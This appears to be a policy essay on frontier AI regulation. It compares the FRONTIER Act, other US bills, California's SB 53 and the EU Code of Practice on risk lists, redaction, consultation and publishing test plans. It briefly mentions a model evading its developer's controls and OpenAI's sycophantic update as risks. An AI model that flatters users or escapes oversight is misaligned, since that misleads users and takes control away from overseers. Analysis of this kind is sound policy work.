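The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, but the July text still shows in detail how a publication duty, private assessors and public rule-making could fit together (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

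The July text adopts most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the figures and the words "single incident". In the item on weapons, it adds help with building cyber weapons, which closes much of California's gap on hacking. It also replaces "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available", which could create a loophole. The bill keeps California's rule that information from another AI model does not count as publicly accessible, but a developer might still argue that *assistance* is publicly available if a rival's popular chatbot offers it.

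The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. The Under Secretary would have to follow section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, the standard procedure for federal rules. Under this procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written views or data from anyone, and considers them before publishing the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Courts also expect the agency to respond to significant comments. Agencies can skip the procedure in some cases, such as when they have good cause.

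This would be a duty to consult, but it would fall on the regulator rather than on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version, from Rep. Trahan's office, calls the rule-making power "narrow". A commenter could ask for clearer threat models or for tests large enough to detect a dangerous effect. But the Under Secretary could not use these rules to add a risk that Congress left out of the definition, such as a chatbot slowly worsening many users' mental health.

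The July text lets the Under Secretary raise the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation, but not lower it. If developers keep finding ways to train frontier models with less computing, more of those models will fall below the threshold, and only another act of Congress could extend the bill to them.

Much would depend on who serves as Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Commerce Secretary would fill the post without Senate confirmation, which the department's other under secretaries need. The essay attributes this to a quirk of naming, since an earlier draft gave similar duties to a director whom the Secretary also appointed.

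#### What developers would publish

Large developers would have to publish a framework, much as in California, and explain material changes to it. The July text defines a large developer as one with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Every frontier developer, large or not, would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

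Large developers would also have to hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own frameworks. The audit would catch broken commitments, such as a company failing to publish results after saying it would, but not commitments that were too weak to begin with.

The bill adds an outside assessment for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. An independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government, would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate. To get its licence, the assessor would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part adequate. Someone other than the developer would therefore make some of the evaluation choices.

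To be "adequate" under the July text, safeguards must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This is a form of risk tolerance that would allow more risk for a more useful model, whereas aviation's fixed limit is the same however useful the aircraft. The assessor would have to estimate the model's benefits, and the bill does not ask the public how it would weigh them.

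The assessor, which the developer hires, would send the developer a report at least every six months. The developer would have to say within 14 days what it is doing about any recommendations. The assessor would then have seven days to say whether the response is good enough, and that opinion would go to the Under Secretary. This looks a lot like a duty to answer comments, except that only the assessor gets to comment.

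#### Who could redact the reports

The July text has two standards for redaction. Under the standard for its own framework and model reports, a developer could remove material on broadly the same grounds as in California, or to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". It would have to justify the redactions publicly and send the full version to the Under Secretary. California requires the developer to keep the full version but not to send it to the state.

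The standard for the assessors' reports is tighter. The developer would publish each report within 30 days of receiving it and could redact only what is reasonably necessary. The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review any redaction they thought too broad. The Under Secretary could read the full report in private and would have 30 days to decide.

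Journalists and researchers could not start such a review. They also could not get the assessors' reports through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts the government's copies. They would depend on officials to notice and challenge excessive redactions.

#### What the revision changed

Rep. Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill does not override stronger state laws, which is the biggest known change. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind it targeted.

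The revised version would let a state require developers to publish their test plans, which the July version would probably have blocked.

The bill lost some support when it was revised, at least for now. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

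### The other bills

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would impose the strictest kind of duty. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would carry out the assessments. This would give the regulator real leverage over a developer's evaluation choices, since the developer could not release a model first and defend its tests later. But requiring approval does not by itself make the tests public. A regulator can approve a model based on tests that nobody else sees, as the current federal reviews show.

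The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. The models would also have to meet government safety standards. This would move much of the choice of what to test from developers to the government. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, make companies specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

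Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills, but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Companies could change their policies a good deal before government evaluators began work. In the 18 months before December 2026, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list of risks, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and several companies rewrote their thresholds.

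When the bill's sponsors released an outline on 19 November, Beyer said they were still seeking input on the text from experts and safety leaders, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. Under the outline, the bill would provide for safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, and would let states adopt stronger protections.

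Senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, both Democrats, and Katie Britt and James Lankford, both Republicans, have a narrower bill on disclosure. Requiring only disclosure leaves developers free to choose their tests, which may make the bill easier for both parties to support. Its value would depend on whether developers have to reveal their choices early enough for anyone to object.

Anthropic has circulated its own confidential draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of it. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The list omits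 chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which appear in SB 53.

Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. They would have to report any listed risk that is imminent within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

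Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflects policies it has openly supported since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now. He has a point about the list. A short list is tolerable for deciding what a developer must assess, because the developer can always assess more. It is riskier as a limit on what the government may stop, because the government could not act on a danger that nobody foresaw, even after someone had found it.

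### Commenting on rules and commenting on choices

Of these proposals, FRONTIER's July text contains the clearest right for the public to be heard on the regulator's rules, which is different from a right to comment on a particular developer's plans.

Suppose the Under Secretary proposes a rule on uplift trials. A statistician comments that small trials are unreliable, and the final rule requires developers to use "enough participants to support a reliable conclusion". The comment does more good than a letter to any single company could, because every large developer has to comply with the rule. A year later, a developer decides that 20 people per group are enough. The statistician has no right to see that plan, and will learn of it, if at all, from the report released with the model.

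If a developer had to consult on its own choices, it would have to consult on that decision while it could still enlarge the groups. Such a duty would also have worked better than a general rule for OpenAI's sycophantic update, because a general rule would have helped only if the people writing it had already thought of flattery.

Consulting on rules produces requirements that bind even companies that would ignore advice. The agency must also address serious objections, and a court can review its actions. Consulting separately on every model would take everyone far more time. Public rules could set the minimum, and comments on each developer's plan could deal with the details. A regulator might try to require developers to consult on their plans through its rules on frameworks, but if its power were as narrow as FRONTIER's, a developer could challenge that in court. If Congress wants developers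 to consult, writing that duty into the bill would be safer.

The table compares the enacted laws, the EU Code, the executive order and FRONTIER's July text.

| | Who sets the risk list | What developers must publish | Who may redact | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The legislature, by defining catastrophic risk; developers choose tests and thresholds | Framework, reasons for material changes, and a report with each new frontier model | The developer, with reasons | Nobody on developers' choices; the state takes input on which companies to cover |
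| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The legislature, with much the same definition | Much the same as in California | The developer, with reasons | Nobody on developers' choices; normally the public on state rules |
| EU Code of Practice | The Code names four risks; developers must look for others | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | The developer, for the public version; almost no redactions for the AI Office | Nobody in particular; consultation is one optional way to study a risk |
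| Executive Order 14409 | The federal government, using classified cyber benchmarks | Nothing; the reviews are formally voluntary | The government has withheld the whole testing framework | The public has no released framework to comment on |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Congress, by defining catastrophic risk; the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks | Framework, model reports, audit reports and, for the largest developers, assessors' reports | The developer, with reasons; officials can have redactions to assessors' reports reviewed | The public on federal rules; nobody on developers' choices, though the largest must answer their assessor |

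## Who should decide which risks count

OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk list without needing outside agreement. California's legislature limited its definition of catastrophic risk to harm from a single incident. The drafters of the EU's code of practice chose four risks that every signatory must assess. Very different people made these choices, and each choice determined which dangers developers would look for.

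The main candidates to decide which risks count are developers, governments, independent experts, and a regulator that decides after an open consultation. The consulting regulator is the best choice for setting a minimum list of risks, mainly because it can draw on what the other three know. But the EU tried something close to this in 2024 and 2025, with mixed results.

### Why tests cannot settle the list

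Deciding which risks count is partly a factual question about how likely a harm is and how many people it would affect. But two people can agree on all the facts and still rank the risks differently.

Suppose a regulator can afford to tackle only one of two risks. The first causes 100 separate deaths a year. The second has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people at once. The expected number of deaths per year is the same:

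100 × 1 = 100

(1 ÷ 10,000) × 1,000,000 = 100

A regulator that counts every death equally has no reason to prefer one to the other. But many people think that a disaster killing a million is worse than a million separate deaths, since it could wipe out a whole city and everything its people had built. One way to express this is to raise the number of deaths in each event to a power slightly above 1, such as 1.2, before multiplying by how often the event happens:

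100 × 1^1.2 = 100

(1 ÷ 10,000) × 1,000,000^1.2 ≈ 1,585

The second risk now scores nearly 16 times as high as the first, although the evidence about both is unchanged. With a power of 0.8, each extra death in a disaster would count for a little less than the one before, and the second risk would score only about 6 times as high as the first.

Some reasons for giving disasters extra weight are factual. A disaster that killed a million people at once might also destroy the hospitals that would have treated the survivors, but the regulator could allow for that by adding the later deaths to the million. The remaining disagreement is about values. A critic could object that a regulator using the power of 1.2 would let 1,500 people die separately every year to avoid a risk that kills 100 a year on average. A defender could answer that an average is a poor guide to an event that would happen at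 most once and that nobody could undo.

Testing a model cannot show which of them is right, but the disagreement matters as much as a large factual error would. With a power of 1.2, the two risks would rank equally only if the yearly chance of the disaster were about 1 in 158,000, roughly a sixteenth of the original figure.

Two risks are also easier to compare when both can be measured in deaths. A legislator has no common unit for comparing a small chance of a biological attack with biased advice to millions of job applicants.

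### Developers

Nobody knows the models better than the companies that make them. A developer can study a model for months before outsiders see it, and can add a risk to its list at any time. OpenAI was already tracking persuasion as a risk almost a year before the EU's drafters produced their first list.

A developer collects the revenue from a release but bears only part of the harm. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have been the developer's customers. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so its losses stop growing once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it.

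*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection, and that a wide range of groups should help to develop safety standards. Its 24 authors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they were not speaking for their employers, and not every author endorsed every claim.

Developers can reply that a serious accident would ruin them through lawsuits and lost trust, so they already have a strong reason to look for dangers. This argument is fairly convincing for a disaster that investigators could trace to one model, but less so for harms that build up slowly across many companies' products, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

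A more practical reply is that a public authority could set the standards and supervise while the manufacturer does most of the checking. American aviation has long worked this way, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how it can fail.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety standards for American aircraft, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every design. It therefore authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. By November 2016, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

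The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had made the first judgement about how dangerous such a fault would be. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that the company had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the fault, but its simulator tests left out the other cockpit alarms that a failed sensor would trigger. A manufacturer has to do less analysis and provide less backup for a fault in a lower category.

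In October 2019, a joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had received only fragmented information about MCAS and so could not independently judge whether Boeing's assessment was good enough. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

The US House transportation committee went further in September 2020, reporting that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and had judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. When Boeing surveyed employees with this authority in 2016, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

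Not every review blamed delegation itself. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective and recommended improving it rather than replacing it.

Congress also kept delegation, but tightened it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA must approve the individual employees whom a large manufacturer selects for this work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can take over a critical function without a command from the pilots. Before the FAA delegates a decision on a critical design feature, it must check any assumptions about how people will react. It can also penalise supervisors who interfere with the employees acting for it. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of this work had reduced interference,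 but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate.

Taking the work away from Boeing would not have solved the problem by itself, since only Boeing had the results of its simulator sessions. The system lacked someone outside the company who could see the assumptions behind the "major" rating and reject it. AI developers have even more freedom than Boeing, which applied standards the FAA had written, because they mostly write their own thresholds.

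### Governments

An elected government has a mandate that no company has, because voters chose it and can remove it. It also has secret intelligence. A developer can test whether its model would help someone make a known weapon, but an intelligence agency may know which groups are trying to make one and where they are stuck. The US government already classifies its benchmarks for cyber risks.

OpenAI made both arguments in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for a federal law published on 2 June 2026. It argued that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, and it called for democratic decisions about the pace of AI development. It also argued that no company can replicate the government's classified intelligence and weapons expertise.

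But the proposal already lists the risks that companies would evaluate their models for: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The list omits manipulation, although OpenAI had included it in its Frontier Governance Framework a month earlier.

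Under the proposal, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would eventually evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. If Congress adopted the proposal unchanged, it would be giving democratic authority to a list of risks that a developer wrote.

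The best-developed criticism comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Its commentary, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), takes its title from OpenAI's proposal and examines each provision. Khan points out that the proposal never defines "severe risk", although the parts on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. It also doesn't define "critical safety incident". This could cause trouble for years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

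Khan considers the narrow meaning of "safety" the most consequential choice in the document. That meaning leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses, which are the subjects of most AI regulation. Khan thinks the choice is defensible because a catastrophe would come from the listed risks. It is also convenient for OpenAI, since rules about everyday harms impose continuing costs on a company that sells products.

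Even among the listed risks, loss of control and recursive self-improvement have no agreed method of measurement, so OpenAI wants the government to develop methods with frontier developers, partly from measurements the developers supply. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement defines what counts as dangerous. This is a strong objection to how the proposal would work, but not to the principle that governments should decide. OpenAI also said it expected others to refine the details, and undefined terms matter much less in a blueprint than they would in a bill.

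#### Two institutes, two new remits

Another drawback of leaving the list to governments is that their priorities change with elections. The British and American governments both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both renamed them in 2025.

Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute, and Labour, which won the July 2024 election, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The change was smaller in practice than it sounded, and the institute has since published research on how well chatbots can change people's political views.

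The American change was sharper. The Biden administration had set up its AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department. In June 2025, five months after Donald Trump returned to office, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden access points and malign influence in foreign AI. That September, the centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Among other things, it measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, a risk few developers listed.

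Weapons and cyberattacks remained priorities through both changes, while bias became less of one. Two cases are limited evidence, but they fit what one might expect, which is that governments of different parties agree about catastrophes and disagree about social harms. A developer required to follow the government's current priorities could plan its biology tests years ahead, but not its discrimination tests.

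A fair reply is that this is how democracy is supposed to work. If voters elect a party that cares less about biased chatbots, its ministers are entitled to spend less on them. Neither institute could make developers adopt its list, so the changes mostly affected what the government studied. The same changes would matter more if a minister could alter a legally binding list by press release. Requiring the minister to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons would slow such changes without preventing them.

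### Independent experts

Biologists, security researchers and statisticians can estimate risks without a model to sell or an election to win. In the example of the two risks, they are the people to ask whether the yearly chance of disaster is closer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 158,000. They may also notice dangers that a company has overlooked or chosen not to test for, as they did with sycophancy.

But experts have no special authority over values. A virologist may know better than anyone how a pandemic would spread, but has no better claim than a bus driver to decide whether the power should be 1 or 1.2. Experts are also not a neutral sample of the public, because people who spend their careers on a danger probably already thought it important, and in a field this small, many have worked for the developers or might want to.

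A good arrangement would be for experts to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and to show how the ranking changes under different weightings. Someone accountable to the public would then choose the weighting. The two jobs can't be completely separated, though, because experts also have to judge how much evidence a risk needs before it goes on the list. When Cohere left out nuclear weapons because it considered the research immature, it was partly deciding how much uncertainty to accept.

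The EU's code of practice shows how a technical judgement can also involve a judgement about values. The European Commission appointed independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the statement they issued with the final text. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the requirements on systemic risk, because the AI Act's definition centres on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They urged the Commission to make clear that it would enforce the requirements only for such risks.

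This reading of the Act is reasonable and keeps the burden off smaller companies. But it also gives discrimination and privacy lower priority, since weaker models cause those harms too. AI researchers are not specially qualified to decide whether a harm deserves less attention because older models also cause it, and many people told the drafters so.

### A regulator acting after open consultation

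A regulator that consults can collect developers' knowledge of their models, governments' intelligence and experts' estimates, and can hear from the people who would be harmed. It then has to decide and defend its decision. The drafting of the EU code is the closest AI regulation has come to this, although the code is voluntary.

#### How the EU chose its four risks

Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society took part in drafting the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which went through four versions in nine months. Torchio and Goodger (2025) compared the versions in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, written for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The first version listed six systemic risks. The second, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), divided risks into "selected systemic risks" and "additional risks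 for consideration". The drafters said they had tried to find compromises between companies and civil society, and expected to make many more changes.

The third version, in March 2025, caused the biggest row. It made only four risks compulsory (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation) and almost everything else optional. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, called the optional list "shockingly broad". The list included major accidents, critical infrastructure, freedom of expression, privacy, child sexual abuse material, the environment, financial stability and democratic processes. It also included discrimination, which they say had been compulsory until then. Two of the three were taking part in the drafting, so their account is probably more reliable than that of Torchio and Goodger, who say discrimination became optional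 in the second version.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains that a developer had to define an unacceptable level of risk only for the four compulsory risks. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the developer had identified. So if a company left out discrimination, which was optional, it didn't have to set a threshold for it, and nobody had to check whether leaving it out was a mistake.

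The drafters had several reasons. They doubted that harms such as discrimination met the Act's definition of a systemic risk, which must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. They thought that other EU laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, dealt with these harms better. They also argued that many of the harms arise in finished products rather than in the underlying model, and that companies could more easily comply with a code that resembled their existing frameworks.

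Children's rights and digital rights groups disputed all of this. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter to the Commission, the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and 14 other organisations and individuals pointed out that almost none of the companies' frameworks seriously addressed human rights or child sexual abuse material. This is their best point, because if the drafters based an official list on what companies already tested for, they would give legal standing to omissions that the list ought to correct.

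The claim that other laws cover these harms also looks weak. CDT, a digital rights group, reviewed each of those laws. The EU's rules on platforms, for example, require risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they don't cover a company that sells a model but runs no large platform. A business that builds a product on someone else's model may have to deal with bias, but it cannot retrain the model, and the draft entitled the business to little information about how the developer had trained and tested the model.

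Both sides had a case on the legal definition. The words about high-impact capabilities support the drafters, but the same sentence of the Act includes negative effects on fundamental rights. The politicians who had negotiated the Act also wrote to the Commission to object to the narrow reading. CDT cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that finding holds for today's models, some discrimination grows with capability and could qualify even under the drafters' reading.

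Others thought the compulsory list was already too demanding. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, warned in its response, *EU AI Act*, that the selected risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers. Large companies, particularly foreign ones, opposed strict rules on risk and repeatedly said they might not sign. The Trump administration also tried to influence the text.

#### What the consultation changed

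The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission published in July 2025, kept the same four compulsory risks. The objectors had wanted discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material added, but none of them were.

They did get a stronger requirement, though. Under the third version, developers could choose whether to consider the optional risks. The final version requires them to look for further systemic risks, drawing on a set of examples that includes most of the old optional list. The examples now include public mental health, which is not in the optional list quoted by Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues. OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy came between the two versions, but nothing in the text shows whether it influenced the drafters.

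Torchio and Goodger welcome this as the end of the division into tiers, but that seems too generous. A signatory must assess the four named risks whatever it thinks of them, but it can drop any other risk by concluding that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Still, the signatory now has to consider other risks before deciding whether to drop them, and to explain its process to the EU's AI Office, which is a real improvement on an optional list.

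The consultation may also have led to less public disclosure. CDT notes that the second version encouraged companies to publish their frameworks and model reports, with redactions, while the third required publication only where it was necessary for dealing with systemic risks. The final text kept the weaker rule.

### Who gets heard

The EU's experience also supports the main objection to consultation, that well-organised companies can dominate it. Torchio and Goodger cite a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission and to dedicated workshops. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) confirms that the Commission offered model providers separate workshops, though it says that the drafters planned some for civil society too. Experts in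 the working groups complained that the process became much less transparent in its last few months, when the drafters were settling the risk list.

The companies also had unusual leverage because the code was voluntary. It would have been an embarrassment if no large developer had signed, so companies could bargain by threatening not to. The civil society letter says its signatories feared that the drafters were under huge pressure to shrink the code to get companies to sign. Meta refused to sign anyway. A regulator writing a binding rule would still face lobbying and lawsuits, but companies could not opt out of the rule.

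Some of the other faults are fairly easy to fix. A regulator can publish every submission and a record of every meeting, and explain its reasons whenever it adds a risk to the list or removes one. Khan accepts that industry must contribute, because much of the expertise is inside the companies, but wants published methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say over the text. Khan also argues that open consultation on changes to binding requirements protects against capture by industry and makes the rules more predictable for companies.

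A regulator's list is harder to keep up to date. The EU's drafters recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Developers can change their own lists faster, as OpenAI did with persuasion. A regulator's list should therefore be a minimum. Developers would have to add serious risks they discover between reviews, and could not drop a listed risk because it had become inconvenient.

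For this to work, the legislature has to let the regulator add risks, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act would not do. Congress could instead define the kinds of harm that count, including harms spread over many separate incidents, and let the regulator name particular risks after consulting. The regulator should also have to publish how it weighed rare disasters against frequent smaller harms. If it had raised death tolls to the power of 1.2, for example, people who think every death should count equally could object.

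## What developers should have to publish, and when

A regulator's minimum list would stop developers from ignoring the best-known risks. Developers would still make the other choices about testing. The law should require them to publish those choices in a plan before they run the tests that determine whether a model is released, and to publish the results when they release it.

Readers who see only the results can't tell whether the developer dropped a test, changed how it scored one, or moved a threshold. If developers published only plans, they could promise thorough tests and never report the results.

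### The risk list

A published list of the risks a developer tests for lets outsiders notice what is missing, as they might have with sycophancy. In a 2025 response to California's advisers on AI policy, CDT argued that developers would also be more reluctant to skip an important test if they had to admit it publicly.

The EU has tried something similar with social media. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess their "systemic risks" every year, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Act names four broad areas: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and public security; and harm to health, children and wellbeing, including gender-based violence. Each company decides which particular risks it has within those areas and how to measure them. It hires an auditor to check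 its work, and must publish the assessment within three months of receiving the audit report.

This timetable is slow. The first companies had to assess their risks by August 2023, but the public could not read most of the assessments until November 2024. At that pace, people would learn about the risks of an AI model after its developer had replaced it.

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of organisations that monitor the Act, reviewed the first reports in March 2025. It criticised the companies for concentrating on what users post and neglecting the effects of their own designs, such as recommendation systems that hold people's attention. Companies described many safeguards but gave little data on whether they worked. The group also found little sign that companies had consulted the people at risk. Under the Act's preamble, companies should involve users, affected groups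 and independent experts "where appropriate", but its binding articles only require them to publish information about any consultation they hold.

These reports partly support critics of publication duties, who often predict boilerplate. But the reviewers could identify the gaps only because the companies had to publish something, and generic text can get a company into trouble with regulators. In July 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that the online marketplace Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products, and that it had relied on general information about its industry instead of details of its own marketplace. A mystery shopping exercise had found that customers were very likely to come across non-compliant baby toys and small electronics.

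The duty to assess a feature before launch has also had some effect. In April 2024, the Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching a scheme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, apparently without assessing the risks first. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and made a binding commitment that August to withdraw it from the EU. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for other failings, including misleading verification badges and poor data access for researchers.

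An AI law should therefore require developers to list the risks they test for and to say which serious risks they considered and left out, with reasons based on their own models. Most frameworks lack those reasons.

### The test plan

Medical researchers have much more experience of publishing plans. A trial might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other things, so the researchers name a primary outcome in advance, meaning the one measure by which they will judge the treatment. Without one, luck will often give them something to celebrate. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each of 20 unrelated outcomes has a 5% chance of looking like a success anyway. The chance that at least one of them does is:

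1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Researchers register a trial by entering its plan, including the primary outcome, in a public database. For many trials of drugs and medical devices, US law requires them to register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report summary results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the primary outcome, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. The law exempts some studies, including the earliest drug trials, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has had a stricter policy of publishing new trials only if the researchers registered them before enrolling anyone.

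*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the most striking evidence for registration. It examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

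In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other measure of heart health did improve significantly. If the researchers had been free to pick their main measure afterwards, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate.

Registration may not have caused the fall. Every unregistered trial in the study is older than every registered one, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference. For example, ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a switch to tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, but they say their study cannot show what caused the fall.

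Studies that compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period have found much smaller differences. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) examined 322 trials on many medical conditions. Treatments tended to look more effective in trials not registered in advance, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among 1,070 trials presented at anaesthesia conferences, *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* found positive results in 67% of those registered in advance and 73% of the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found no significant difference for acupuncture trials. Registration probably reduces exaggeration somewhat, but legislators shouldn't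 expect anything like a fall from 57% to 8%.

One reason may be that researchers often depart from their registered plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 against the plan its researchers had made public beforehand. Of 67 trials, 58 had left out planned outcomes, added new ones without saying so, or swapped primary and secondary outcomes. On average, a trial contained more than five undeclared new outcomes.

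The team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The five journals published 23 of the letters, and two of them rejected every letter they received, although all five had endorsed the reporting rules that the trials broke. Registration made the switches visible, but checking each trial still took someone one to seven hours, and the journals often did nothing about the result. An AI law should give the job of checking to a regulator or an auditor, who can demand a correction.

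Some AI companies already report selectively when they want to show how capable their models are. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that some have tested several versions of a model to score well on particular benchmarks, or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the incentive is reversed, because a developer preparing a launch would rather find none. Registration would make it harder to run five tests and leave out the one that went badly.

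However, publishing the plan would not stop a developer from planning a test too weak to find anything. If the model in the invented trial really doubled the success rate from 25% to 50%, the trial, with 20 novices in each group, would find a statistically significant difference well under half the time. A developer that stops a release only for a significant difference could publish this plan, follow it exactly, and probably still release the model. Publishing the plan helps only if somebody who understands statistics reads it in time to object.

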